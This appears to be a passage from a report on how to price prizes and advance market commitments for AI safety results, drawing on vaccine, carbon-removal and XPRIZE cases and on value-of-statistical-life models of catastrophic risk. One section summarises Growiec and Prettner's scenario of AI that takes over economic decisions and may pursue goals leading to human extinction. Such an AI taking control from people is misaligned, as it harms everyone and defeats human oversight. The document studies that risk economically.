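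There is better evidence that the AMC sped up distribution. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the vaccine, and annual deliveries exceeded 160 million doses. Boston Consulting Group found that 53 countries introduced it within six years, compared with 19 each for the earlier vaccines against rotavirus and Hib (a bacterium that causes meningitis). Kremer and colleagues calculate that if coverage had grown as slowly as rotavirus vaccine coverage did, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

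Not all of that gain was due to the AMC. Campaigners had spent years making governments aware of the disease, the World Health Organization had strongly recommended the vaccine, and Gavi paid most of the countries' costs. According to Gavi's evaluation, demand would plausibly have been high even without the AMC. Kremer and colleagues helped design the AMC, so they have an interest in its success.

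On a rough calculation, if the AMC caused the whole gain, its $1.5 billion bought healthy years for at most $125 each, plus $83 to buy and deliver the vaccine, or at most $208 in total. If it caused only a tenth of the gain, the total rises to about $1,330. That is still below $1,638, the average income per head in the eligible countries, which the World Health Organization used as the threshold for a highly cost-effective programme. But on either assumption, a donor who could buy healthy years elsewhere for $150 would have done better to do so. The calculation leaves out any gains after 2018, so it somewhat understates the AMC's benefits. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, gives a less favourable estimate of $4,722 per child saved, which is high for a vaccine programme.

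Supply also fell short in the early years. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children without access to it. MSF blames cautious manufacturers and demand forecasts that were too low, while Gavi's evaluation calls the forecasts structurally optimistic. Boston Consulting Group traces the shortages to the first three rounds of contracts, in which the buyers deliberately ordered less than the forecast to keep some money for a third manufacturer. GSK and Pfizer then expanded less than they might have. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute, qualified only in 2019, almost at the end of the scheme. Demand had also stopped growing by then. Precision Vaccinations (2021) reports that purchases fell 14% in 2020, to 139 million doses.

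### Whether it overpaid

GSK and Pfizer received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. MSF argues that the designers knew too little about production costs to negotiate well, and that a lower price might still have been enough. In June 2020 the Serum Institute agreed to supply its vaccine at $2 a dose, which Gavi (2020) describes as 43% below the starting price. Usher (2020) reports in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* that two days later the donors moved the remaining money to a new COVID-19 fund.

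The $2 price doesn't show that anyone would have accepted $2 in 2010. The Serum Institute had a cheaper product and substantial grants, and it entered the market a decade later. Kremer and colleagues also argue that the right test is the lowest price at which a firm will take part, not production cost. That price can be higher than production cost, for instance because a firm fears that middle-income countries will demand the same discount.

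Their main defence is that underpaying would have been a far worse mistake than overpaying. They compare the $3.50 price with a $2 price that the firms might refuse. The lower price would save $1.50 a dose, but a refusal would lose the roughly 0.063 healthy years that each dose saves. If the savings could buy healthy years elsewhere at $1,638 each, the lower price is worth trying only if the risk of refusal is below 1.5%. At $500 each, the limit is 5.4%, and at $150 it is 25%.

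So the dispute is partly about what else the donors could have done with the money. If they had excellent alternatives, they should have bargained harder. The calculation also compares only two prices and assumes that the designers didn't know the firms' costs, whereas MSF argues that they should have demanded the cost data. For AI safety, where a result might be worth many times its cost, the same reasoning supports a generous award, but only when the funder is confident that the product works. In the pneumococcal case, late-stage trials had already removed most of the doubt about that.

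### Frontier and the British chip commitment

When Frontier launched in 2022, buyers had spent a total of about $30 million on permanent carbon removal, and fewer than 10,000 tonnes had been removed worldwide. Its founders reasoned that committing about thirty times all earlier spending would convince enough suppliers to start building. They launched with $925 million, though they argued over whether even that would be enough. The total has since passed $1 billion.

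Frontier's target was a method that could eventually cost less than $100 a tonne, remove more than half a billion tonnes a year and keep the carbon out of the air for over 1,000 years. Its early purchases cost much more than that. In 2023 it agreed to pay Charm Industrial, which turns plant waste into oil and injects it underground, $53 million for 112,000 tonnes, or about $470 a tonne. Later that year it agreed to pay Lithos Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on farmland, $57 million for 154,000 tonnes, or about $370 a tonne. At those prices, $925 million would buy between two and two and a half million tonnes. That is a tiny fraction of what the climate needs, but the amount removed matters less than whether building the first plants makes later ones cheaper.

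At the end of 2023, Frontier surveyed founders of companies in its latest group of early purchases. Works in Progress reports that 71% said Frontier's launch had played a role in their decision to start a carbon-removal company, and 94% said Frontier had accelerated their progress. The survey was anonymous, but it covered only firms that Frontier had chosen to pay and had no comparison group. Even so, it is more direct evidence of new firms entering the field than anything from the pneumococcal scheme, where the main suppliers were already at work.

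Frontier's biggest risk is that nobody takes over as buyer when its money runs out. Companies with climate targets can meet them more cheaply in other ways, so large-scale demand depends on governments, and Frontier spends much of its time lobbying for policies that would create it. Its co-founder admits that this demand may never appear.

The British government has applied the idea to AI chips, which already have a large commercial market. In November 2025 it announced an AMC of up to £100 million, promising to buy AI hardware from British start-ups if it meets agreed performance standards. The commitment is meant to help young firms find their first customer. That is a much easier problem than Frontier's, because a firm whose chip performs well can then find other buyers without help.

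### What small purses have attracted

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course of about 140 miles. No entrant got much further than seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in 2005, and five vehicles finished a similar course. The larger prize doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the teams also had another year to work and had learned from the first failure.

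Kudymowa and colleagues cite an estimate that entrants in the DARPA challenge spent 50 times the prize money. They also describe a study by Sigurdson (2021), which used data on more than 1,600 scientists to compare participants with similar researchers who had not taken part. Over the following ten years, the participants gained 31% more co-authors a year. That suggests the contest had a lasting effect on how people worked, though it doesn't show that self-driving cars arrived any sooner.

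Entrants for other prizes have also spent much more than the purse, but the ratios are uncertain. For the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for private spaceflight, Kudymowa and colleagues found one source that implies entrants spent at least ten times the purse and another that gives a figure of 40 times. They did not vet these figures, and they suspect that successful prizes are more likely to be studied. They guess that entrants for large prizes spend two to ten times the purse.

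According to the simple theory, teams as a group shouldn't spend more than they expect to win. When they do, they either want something besides the cash, such as publicity or a lead in a future market, or overrate their chances. A funder therefore can't work out the cost of attracting attempts from an earlier prize's purse alone. Sponsors paid for spacecraft and robot cars partly because they made good television. Work on securing model weights won't make good television, and much of it would have to stay secret.

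In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. The target was clear and easy to test, and a team won in 2009. But Netflix's engineers later explained that they had not put the full winning system into service, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of installing it. They did use two methods from an earlier stage of the contest. A safety prize based only on a benchmark score could also reward work that nobody uses, which is a reason to hold back part of the money until somebody uses the result.

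### Prizes that nobody won

XPRIZE, an American non-profit that runs large technology contests, launched Feed the Next Billion in December 2020. It offered $15 million for convincing alternatives to chicken breast and fish fillet, including $10 million for the top three places. More than 350 teams started, and six reached the final in July 2024. XPRIZE then decided to pay none of the $10 million. Combs (2024), who had watched the judges taste the food in Abu Dhabi three months earlier, confirms the outcome in *XPrize plant-based fish and cell-based chicken competition ends without a winner*.

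Four of the six finalists objected publicly, saying that they had met every pass/fail requirement and that under the rules the three highest scorers should then have won. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand* also quotes judge Kantha Shelke as saying that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant replied that the public guidelines contained no such minimum. XPRIZE (2024) said that the teams had come close, and noted that its judges have "sole and absolute discretion" to declare no winner.

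XPRIZE may have been within its rights, but the judge and the contestants disagreed on a point that the published rules should have settled. Several better-known companies had already left the contest in early 2023, after a rule change gave the main sponsor 90 days to claim first refusal on investments and licences. Contestants told AgFunderNews that no company raising venture capital could accept that condition.

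Discretion like this makes a prize less attractive, so the funder has to offer more. Suppose teams see a 20% chance that the judges will reject a result that meets the target. The $102 million pot that would cover 40 attempts at the livestock vaccine would then have to rise to about $128 million to attract the same number, an increase that a clear pass mark would avoid.

A prize can be well run and still go unclaimed. The Google Lunar XPRIZE had a clear target, offering $20 million for landing a robot on the moon, plus $10 million in smaller prizes. CNN's *XPrize ends its $30 million race to moon without a winner* (2018) reports that the contest closed after a decade because none of the five remaining teams would launch before the deadline. In XPRIZE's genome-sequencing contest, by contrast, the industry moved past the contest's goals without its help, according to XPRIZE. If that prize had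 stayed open, it could have paid for something the market had already supplied.

### What statistical studies say about prize size

Kudymowa and colleagues found very few studies that credibly compared prizes with what would have happened without them. Only one, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), tested whether inducement prizes increase invention. It examined nearly 2,000 awards by the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939, with about 15,000 entries. In one version of the analysis, each additional medal was associated with 8% more patents. Medals appeared to be a stronger incentive than cash, and developing an entry typically cost three times what the winner received. Kudymowa and colleagues trust the direction of this result but doubt that much can be learned from it about modern contests in other fields.

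The evidence for prizes that reward finished work is stronger. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) matched scientific topics that had won prizes with similar topics that had not, in a dataset of 405 prizes and 11,000 topics. Over the following five to ten years, the winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than their matches. But a topic can gain researchers at the expense of its neighbours. Another study in the review found that papers by scientists working close to a prizewinner lost citations, except in neglected fields. AI safety could gain from such a shift if the extra researchers came from work on making models more capable, but would gain little if they came from other safety problems.

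The review covers six studies on whether more money produces more invention. Some found that cash increased innovation compared with recognition alone, while others found medals more effective. Overall, the link between the size of the prize and the amount of inventive activity was weak. Kudymowa and colleagues conclude that funders should put more effort into prestige and less into very large prizes. Prestige also costs money, though, and one expert they quote says that a $50,000 prize can cost $500,000 a year to run once publicity and administration are included.

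That conclusion probably goes too far for the kind of award considered here. Funders tend to offer more for harder problems, so we would expect a weak link between purse and output even if larger purses did increase output. Many of the studies also concern individuals or small contests. The cleanest experiment on how to divide a purse found that a single winner's prize produced more novel software than several smaller ones, but it had 184 participants and up to $15,000 at stake. A medal may be enough to make a researcher give up some evenings, but a security firm whose investors have put $50 million into new hardware needs money to repay them.

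The number of entrants has clearer effects. In a study of 10,000 software contests, having more entrants made each one try less hard, but it raised the chance of an outstanding solution when the problem was highly uncertain. This agrees with the theory of independent attempts and is a reason to open an award to many entrants when nobody knows which approach will work.

In April 2025 XPRIZE awarded $100 million for carbon removal, its largest purse up to then. Energy Connects' *Musk Foundation-Backed XPRIZE Awards $100 Million for Carbon Removal* (2025) reports that 1,300 companies competed and that the $50 million grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on Indian farmland. The contest ran while Frontier was buying from the same young industry, so it would be very hard to separate the effect of the prize from that of the purchases.

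### When there is no buyer yet

The pneumococcal AMC could be comparatively small because demand from other customers had already justified the research. The US government, for example, was paying $137 a dose for the same kind of vaccine. Most AI safety research has no such customers, so the funder would have to cover the whole cost of the research and perhaps of using the result. Neither the AMC's $1.5 billion nor its ratio to the benefits is therefore a useful guide to how large an AI safety commitment should be.

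The AMC's method of tying money to capacity is more useful, provided the product is nearly ready. Developers already buy some protection for their model weights, so a funder could pay for additional protection and tie each payment to the number of data centres that have it switched on. A reliable test for deception is further off and has few natural customers, so it is more like carbon removal. Frontier's approach of buying small amounts early at high prices makes sense for a target like this, but only if someone will eventually pay for the finished product or a government will require it.

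For distant products, Kremer and colleagues recommend that users contribute part of the price, so that the funder pays nothing under an AMC if the need disappears. Their example is a malaria vaccine that becomes useless because genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes. If there are no users yet, the funder needs another way to end the commitment, such as an expiry date or a rule that cancels the award if a comparable method becomes freely available. The announcement should state such a rule, since the XPRIZE food contest shows how teams react when they learn of a condition only after doing the work.

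Firms may also lobby over the choice of target. Kremer and colleagues point out that a firm with a product close to the market has more reason to press for an award than one with an early idea, and may try to get rivals' approaches excluded from the specification. An AI developer with a half-finished safeguard would have the same incentive. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching distant and near targets together, or having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the funding. If donors choose a target and earmark the money before anyone has worked out the details, the designers have little reason to spend less than the full amount.

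## Pricing lower risk by lives saved and economic output

The measures that earlier sponsors used don't help much in valuing a result whose main benefit is a smaller chance of catastrophe. Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether a road barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost, so they put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. Several economists and philosophers have applied this method to AI.

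### Where the $10 million comes from

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is a price for many small reductions in risk, so we can't infer from it what anyone would accept for certain death.

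People rarely buy a cut in risk on its own, so economists infer the price from other choices. The main method compares the wages of similar workers in jobs that differ in danger. If workers get $1,000 a year more for facing an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Purchases of bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags give similar evidence. Buying a $50 alarm that cuts the buyer's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 implies a VSL of at least $5 million, and choosing not to buy it implies a lower one. Both methods assume that people know the risks and have a real choice. Wage studies also overrepresent people who mind danger less than most.

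Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency and the health department both used figures close to $12 million. The customary $10 million is a round number slightly below the three agencies' main figures.

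### One chance in a million

There are about 340 million Americans. If each life is valued at $10 million, cutting the chance that all of them die by one in a million prevents 340 expected deaths and is worth $3.4 billion to the United States alone, or $10 per American.

The $3.4 quadrillion is only a step in the calculation. Nobody could pay it, since it is about 118 times the country's yearly output. But people can easily pay $10, and the risk reduction from a single safety result will usually be closer to the one priced at $10 than to the one priced at $3.4 quadrillion.

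Valuing people by their output gives a lower figure. US output per person is about $85,000 a year, so 40 years would total $3.4 million, a third of the VSL, and discounting future output would lower it further. Adding the two figures would count some of the loss twice, because people who pay to stay alive are paying partly for their future consumption.

Economic output matters more for disasters that most people survive. Most of the harm a thief could do with stolen model weights may be of this kind. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the chance of a loss that size by one in a million is worth $16 million, about a two-hundredth of the value of an equal cut in the chance of everyone dying. A funder therefore has to decide which harms a result prevents before choosing a value for $H$, the size of the harm.

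### How much of GDP a 1% risk would justify

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States cut economic activity by about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

The comparison is loose because the deaths behind the 0.3% happened despite the lost output and don't show how many deaths the 4% prevented. Jones also grants that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, given a mortality rate of 0.44%.

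The VSL gives a more direct argument. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over the 10 to 20 years before the risk arrives, that comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. Jones then allows for the possibility that money doesn't remove the risk very well. In his model, a society spends a share $s$ of its income on lowering a one-off risk of extinction, and the best share satisfies

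$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk, $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. If that life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, $v$ is about 180. Jones uses cautious values of 1% for $\delta$ and 0.01 for $\eta$, so the product of all three is 1.8%.

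For the full calculation he needs to say how risk responds to money:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\delta_0 + \varphi\delta_0 e^{-\alpha x}$$

With no spending ($x=0$), the risk is $\delta_0$. Unlimited spending removes only the fraction $\varphi$ of it, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. The baseline values are assumptions rather than measurements: $\delta_0$ is 1%, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk.

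In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces optimal spending to 8.3%. Jones also runs ten million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%, the share of it that spending can remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It is at least 1% in 65% of them, which is the source of the claim that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. It is zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

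These figures come from the March 2025 draft, whose equations appear to count the cost of only one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older when the risk arrives, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years of consumption per person, a quarter of what it costs. Counting all ten years lowers the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline to zero, and the model then gives 15.8% only if the initial risk is 10% instead of 1%. The 1.8% in the simpler calculation falls to about 0.18%, and well under half of the simulations would support spending 1%.

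This doesn't show that safety spending is a bad buy, because Jones assumes that spending a full year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would only lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That is nearly $12 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction, more than three times the $3.4 billion benefit. If safety work costs much less than that, large budgets are easy to justify at a risk of 1%, so the case for them depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

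### A government's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic about how much risk reduction a dollar buys. They ask whether a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would pass the test that agencies apply to ordinary safety rules.

The calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade at a constant rate. The calculation counts only events that kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such an event this decade is about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

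Shulman and Thornley put the cost of the package at less than $400 billion and assume that it lowers the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of a statistical life (VSL), $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate that agencies use. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. Their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

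The valuation is deliberately cautious, and the package would break even if it cut risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that it would cut risk by 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend this estimate by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That claim is plausible, but it mostly restates the estimate.

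They have a better argument for pandemics. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, so cutting the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, and they think the pandemic measures would cost less than that. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI.

The package costs $400 million for each one-in-a-million cut in risk, about a thirtieth of the cost Jones assumes. Both figures are judgements, and they differ by a much larger factor than do the values of $7 million and $12 million for a life.

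### Paying to remove the risk altogether

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all humanity. The planner faces the arrival of AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. If such AI takes over the main decisions, the economy might grow by 30% a year, but the AI may have goals that lead to human extinction, immediately or later.

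They first ask how much risk the planner would accept for that growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. With a coefficient of 1, the limit is 45%.

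They then suppose that nobody can stop the AI and ask what share of annual consumption the planner would give up forever to make it safe. They use a coefficient of 1 because higher values make the planner give up almost everything. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption a year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They report at least 10% for a case they link to AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate.

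The lowest payment in Growiec and Prettner's table, 12% of consumption, is for avoiding a risk about 200 times LeCun's estimate, which is below 0.01%. They match his estimate by setting the chance of an AI takeover at 0.5%, but their calculation begins after the takeover has happened, when there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. Including the chance that no takeover happens cuts the payment to about 0.06% of consumption, or some $12 billion a year for the United States.

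The 12% also depends on the ratio of today's consumption to the minimum needed to survive. The published results imply a ratio of about 47,000, which means a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. With a ratio of 50 and everything else the same, the 12% falls to about 5%.

Even a correct figure of this kind would be the value of removing the whole risk, and the planner cannot pay for a partial reduction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity is investing far too little in safety research. Their figures support that conclusion only if research can lower the risk at a reasonable price, and their model does not include what research achieves.

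### Who counts among future people

Jones's baseline gives no weight to people not yet born. A variation adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average adult. That triples the value at stake and raises the share from the baseline 15.8% to 29.5%.

Shulman and Thornley also base their case on people now alive, who would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. That portion is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test without counting later generations. They leave out the unborn deliberately. Some philosophers think the non-existence of future generations would be so great a loss that it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would never accept such a policy and that ordinary cost-benefit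 analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, humanity's consumption counts forever, and only the discount rate limits the weight of the distant future. Every figure therefore includes future people, and their share can't be separated out. At 3% discounting and 30% growth, the planner implicitly values survival at about 690 years of current consumption, nearly four times the figure implied by a $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL). The two measure different things, so a funder can't average the planner's payment with a VSL estimate. A public funder will usually want a figure for people now alive, with any allowance for later generations shown separately.

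### Valuing a result by the delay it saves

A safety result can also be valuable because it lets developers proceed sooner. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. Halving the share for capability research adds 4.1 months, and cutting it by one percentage point adds 0.11 months. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free when the research ends.

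A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), studies a regulator who caps the monthly chance of catastrophe. A company has to build up enough safety knowledge to stay under the cap. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, it can halve the danger in 2.9 months, so being given a method that did the same would save it up to 2.9 months. Under such a cap, better safety research shortens the delay but doesn't change the permitted level of risk.

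Gan's model contains no prices, but a funder can supply one for a month of service. The results imply that a month of delay deprives customers of as much value as 1.9 to 3.4 average months of service. The loss exceeds one month's worth because the delay postpones the most valuable services, which come at the end. The higher figure applies if customers can use all the computing power that the research frees. If an average month of service is worth $10 billion to customers, a result that avoids a month of delay is worth $19 billion to $34 billion.

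This approach avoids the VSL, and a developer's customers and revenue give some evidence of what a month of progress is worth. But however much safer a result makes a model, it saves time only if something is delaying development, such as a regulation or a commitment that the company will keep. For example, if a rule barred a company from training its next model until it had secured its weights, an award that brought the security measure forward by two months would be worth two months of progress. The company would keep much of that gain, so it could reasonably pay part of the award.

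A funder should add the value of time saved to the value of lives saved only if the result delivers both. *Risk Ceilings* reports the two separately, as services and risk. The terms can also be confusing, because *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses "the value of a month" to mean the reduction in danger from one more month of delay, which is close to the opposite of a month saved. The figures in all this work illustrate a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. They are not estimates of how quickly safety research works.

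### Large risks and limited budgets

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and it can't be applied to large ones. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At the same rate, avoiding even a 1% risk would cost $100,000, which is more than a year's income for most people. So the VSL probably overstates what people could pay to remove a large risk entirely.

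The objection is much weaker against a prize for a single result. If the result lowers everyone's risk by one in a million, the payment is $10 per person, and the size of the remaining risk has little effect on what people can afford.

Another objection is that the VSL is based on deaths that happen one at a time, while extinction leaves no survivors. Growiec and Prettner suggest that individuals may accept more risk to their own lives than humanity should accept to its survival. Shulman and Thornley add that British and American officials have recommended higher values for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths, and that a similar premium would make sense for deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. These points suggest that $10 million is too low for a catastrophe, but we can't derive a better number from them.

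How much people would pay to lower their risk also depends on their income. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American level, so if the VSL rises in proportion to income, the average person's life is valued at about $1.7 million. Many people find it offensive to value a Kenyan's life below an American's, and a funder can avoid this by using one figure for everybody. But that doesn't increase the funder's budget, and a foundation that can save lives cheaply elsewhere has to consider what else its money could do. Kudymowa and colleagues estimated that the pneumococcal scheme saved a child for $4,722. The table shows the value, on each basis, of the same one-in-a-million cut in the chance that everyone dies.

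| Whose lives, and at what value | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| Americans, $10 million each | $3.4 billion |
| Everyone alive, $10 million each | $80 billion |
| Everyone alive, in proportion to income | about $13 billion |
| Everyone alive, at the cost of saving a child by vaccination | $38 million |

The last figure is about 2,000 times smaller than the second because the first three measure what the cut is worth to the people it protects, while the fourth is what it would cost to save as many lives another way. The fourth is the right test for a charity that wants to save as many people now alive as possible and can still find vaccination programmes to fund. Shulman and Thornley's package does badly on that test. It costs $80,000 per life saved worldwide, 17 times the cost of saving a child with the vaccine, although its cost per American life saved, about $2.2 million, is well within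 what the US government pays. A charity would prefer the package only if it valued future generations or believed that the package removes much more risk than 0.1 points.

Governments can get closer to the worldwide figures by sharing costs. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 points. It is too expensive for the United States on their cautious assumptions, but would be worthwhile for a group of countries.

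### Discounting and unbounded losses

Discounting matters less for near-term results than the debate about it suggests. It would hardly change the value of a security measure that works for the next three years. Over ten years, it reduces Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion benefit to about $945 billion at 3% a year and $646 billion at 7%. For distant dangers, the choice of rate can determine how much prevention is worth. Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 92% of consumption to avoid certain extinction in a hundred years at a 3% discount rate, but only 27% at 5%.

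The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis can break down for catastrophic climate change. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. Suppose a disaster that leaves people ten times poorer than another is ten times less likely, but makes an extra dollar worth a hundred times more to the survivors. Then the worse the disaster, the more it adds to the expected value of protection, and the total has no limit. Taken literally, the argument implies that society should pay almost any price for a little more safety.

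A common reply is that people don't treat death as infinitely bad. They take dangerous jobs for finite pay, and economists use that pay to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL). If the worst outcome for each American is a loss of $10 million, the total can't exceed $3.4 quadrillion, whatever the probabilities are. Weitzman himself kept the total finite by using a floor on consumption linked to the VSL, but the result then depends on where the floor is set, and data on ordinary disasters can't show where to set it.

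The reply also covers only people now alive. Growiec and Prettner point out that, without discounting, a future in which humans never die out is infinitely valuable. Giving the good outcome infinite value can also lead to reckless choices. With low risk aversion and 1% discounting, their planner would build the AI at any chance of extinction short of certainty. If the loss from extinction is infinite, every result that lowers the risk at all is infinitely valuable, so a funder can't rank one against another. A funder should therefore state a maximum loss and show how the answer changes when that maximum is ten times higher or lower.

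### Doubtful forecasts of the risk

All of these valuations depend on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates ranging from below 0.01% to above 95%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley mention that answers to an earlier, similar survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording.

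Their defence is that their package is worthwhile as long as the risk exceeds some low level. That argument works for a yes-or-no decision about a large programme but not for setting a price, because the value of a result usually rises in proportion to the risk. For example, if the risk is 0.38%, which Growiec and Prettner give as the view of a group of skilled forecasters, a result that removes a thousandth of the risk is worth about $13 billion to Americans. If the risk is 20%, the same result is worth $680 billion.

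The disagreement affects the award less than the value, because the award rises far more slowly, as the livestock example showed. A funder who thinks the true risk is between 0.38% and 20% can still set a sensible award if the value of a success, even at 0.38%, is well above its cost.

### From a worthwhile total to one result

Even if the US government accepted that it should spend 1% of GDP a year, or $290 billion, on making AI safer, it still wouldn't know whether to offer $5 million or $5 billion for a better way to protect model weights. The total is a value for the whole programme, and the projects within it can differ enormously in value.

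The total value of Shulman and Thornley's package doesn't show how much its AI work is worth. They itemise about $320 billion of costs, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. If the pandemic and nuclear measures delivered the whole 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, the package would pass its cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing. On their cautious valuation, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 15 in a million, but they don't estimate how much of the cut comes from AI work. Dividing the programme's total value by the number of projects wouldn't give the value of one result either, because some projects will fail and a few may produce most of the benefit.

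Results also overlap. Suppose theft of model weights adds 40 in a million to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and each of two security measures would independently stop half of all thefts. The first installed removes 20 in a million, worth $68 billion a year to Americans. The second can stop only half of the remaining thefts, so it removes 10 in a million and is worth $34 billion. Installing them in the opposite order would swap the values. A funder who values each measure at $68 billion counts $34 billion twice. The funder should price the second award assuming somebody will win the first, or offer one award for a given reduction in thefts and let teams combine methods.

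## Asking the public what lower risk is worth

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices people make about their own safety. Nobody buys a smaller chance of national catastrophe, so economists have no such choices to study for most of the benefits of an AI safety result. Environmental economists had the same problem with wild places that people care about but never visit, so they asked people what they would pay to protect those places.

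In contingent valuation, researchers tell people about a public benefit, how the government would provide it, and how households would pay for it. Each person then hears one price and votes for or against the proposal. Different groups hear different prices, so the researchers can see how support falls as the price rises. They use the votes to estimate what a household would pay, then multiply that amount by the number of households.

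In a choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in several ways. One package might cut the yearly risk of a disaster by 10 in a million for a $20 tax, and another by 20 in a million for $50. From many such choices, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate how much extra tax people will accept for each extra bit of safety. *Conservation or deterioration in heritage sites?* (2019) applies the method to preserving historic places. A choice experiment suits a funder who hasn't settled what to buy, because researchers can price several features with one survey, while contingent valuation suits a single proposal that people can accept or reject.

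### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The state wanted to claim for the loss to Americans who would never go there, as well as to people who used the area. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe the survey they built for the state's lawsuit. Developing it took 18 months, six focus groups and four pilot surveys.

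Interviewers visited a random sample of about 1,600 homes across the United States. The response rate was 75%, which gave 1,043 interviews of about 40 minutes each. Interviewers spent nearly half of each interview describing the spill and a plan to prevent another one. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years. Oil companies would pay a special tax towards the plan, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax.

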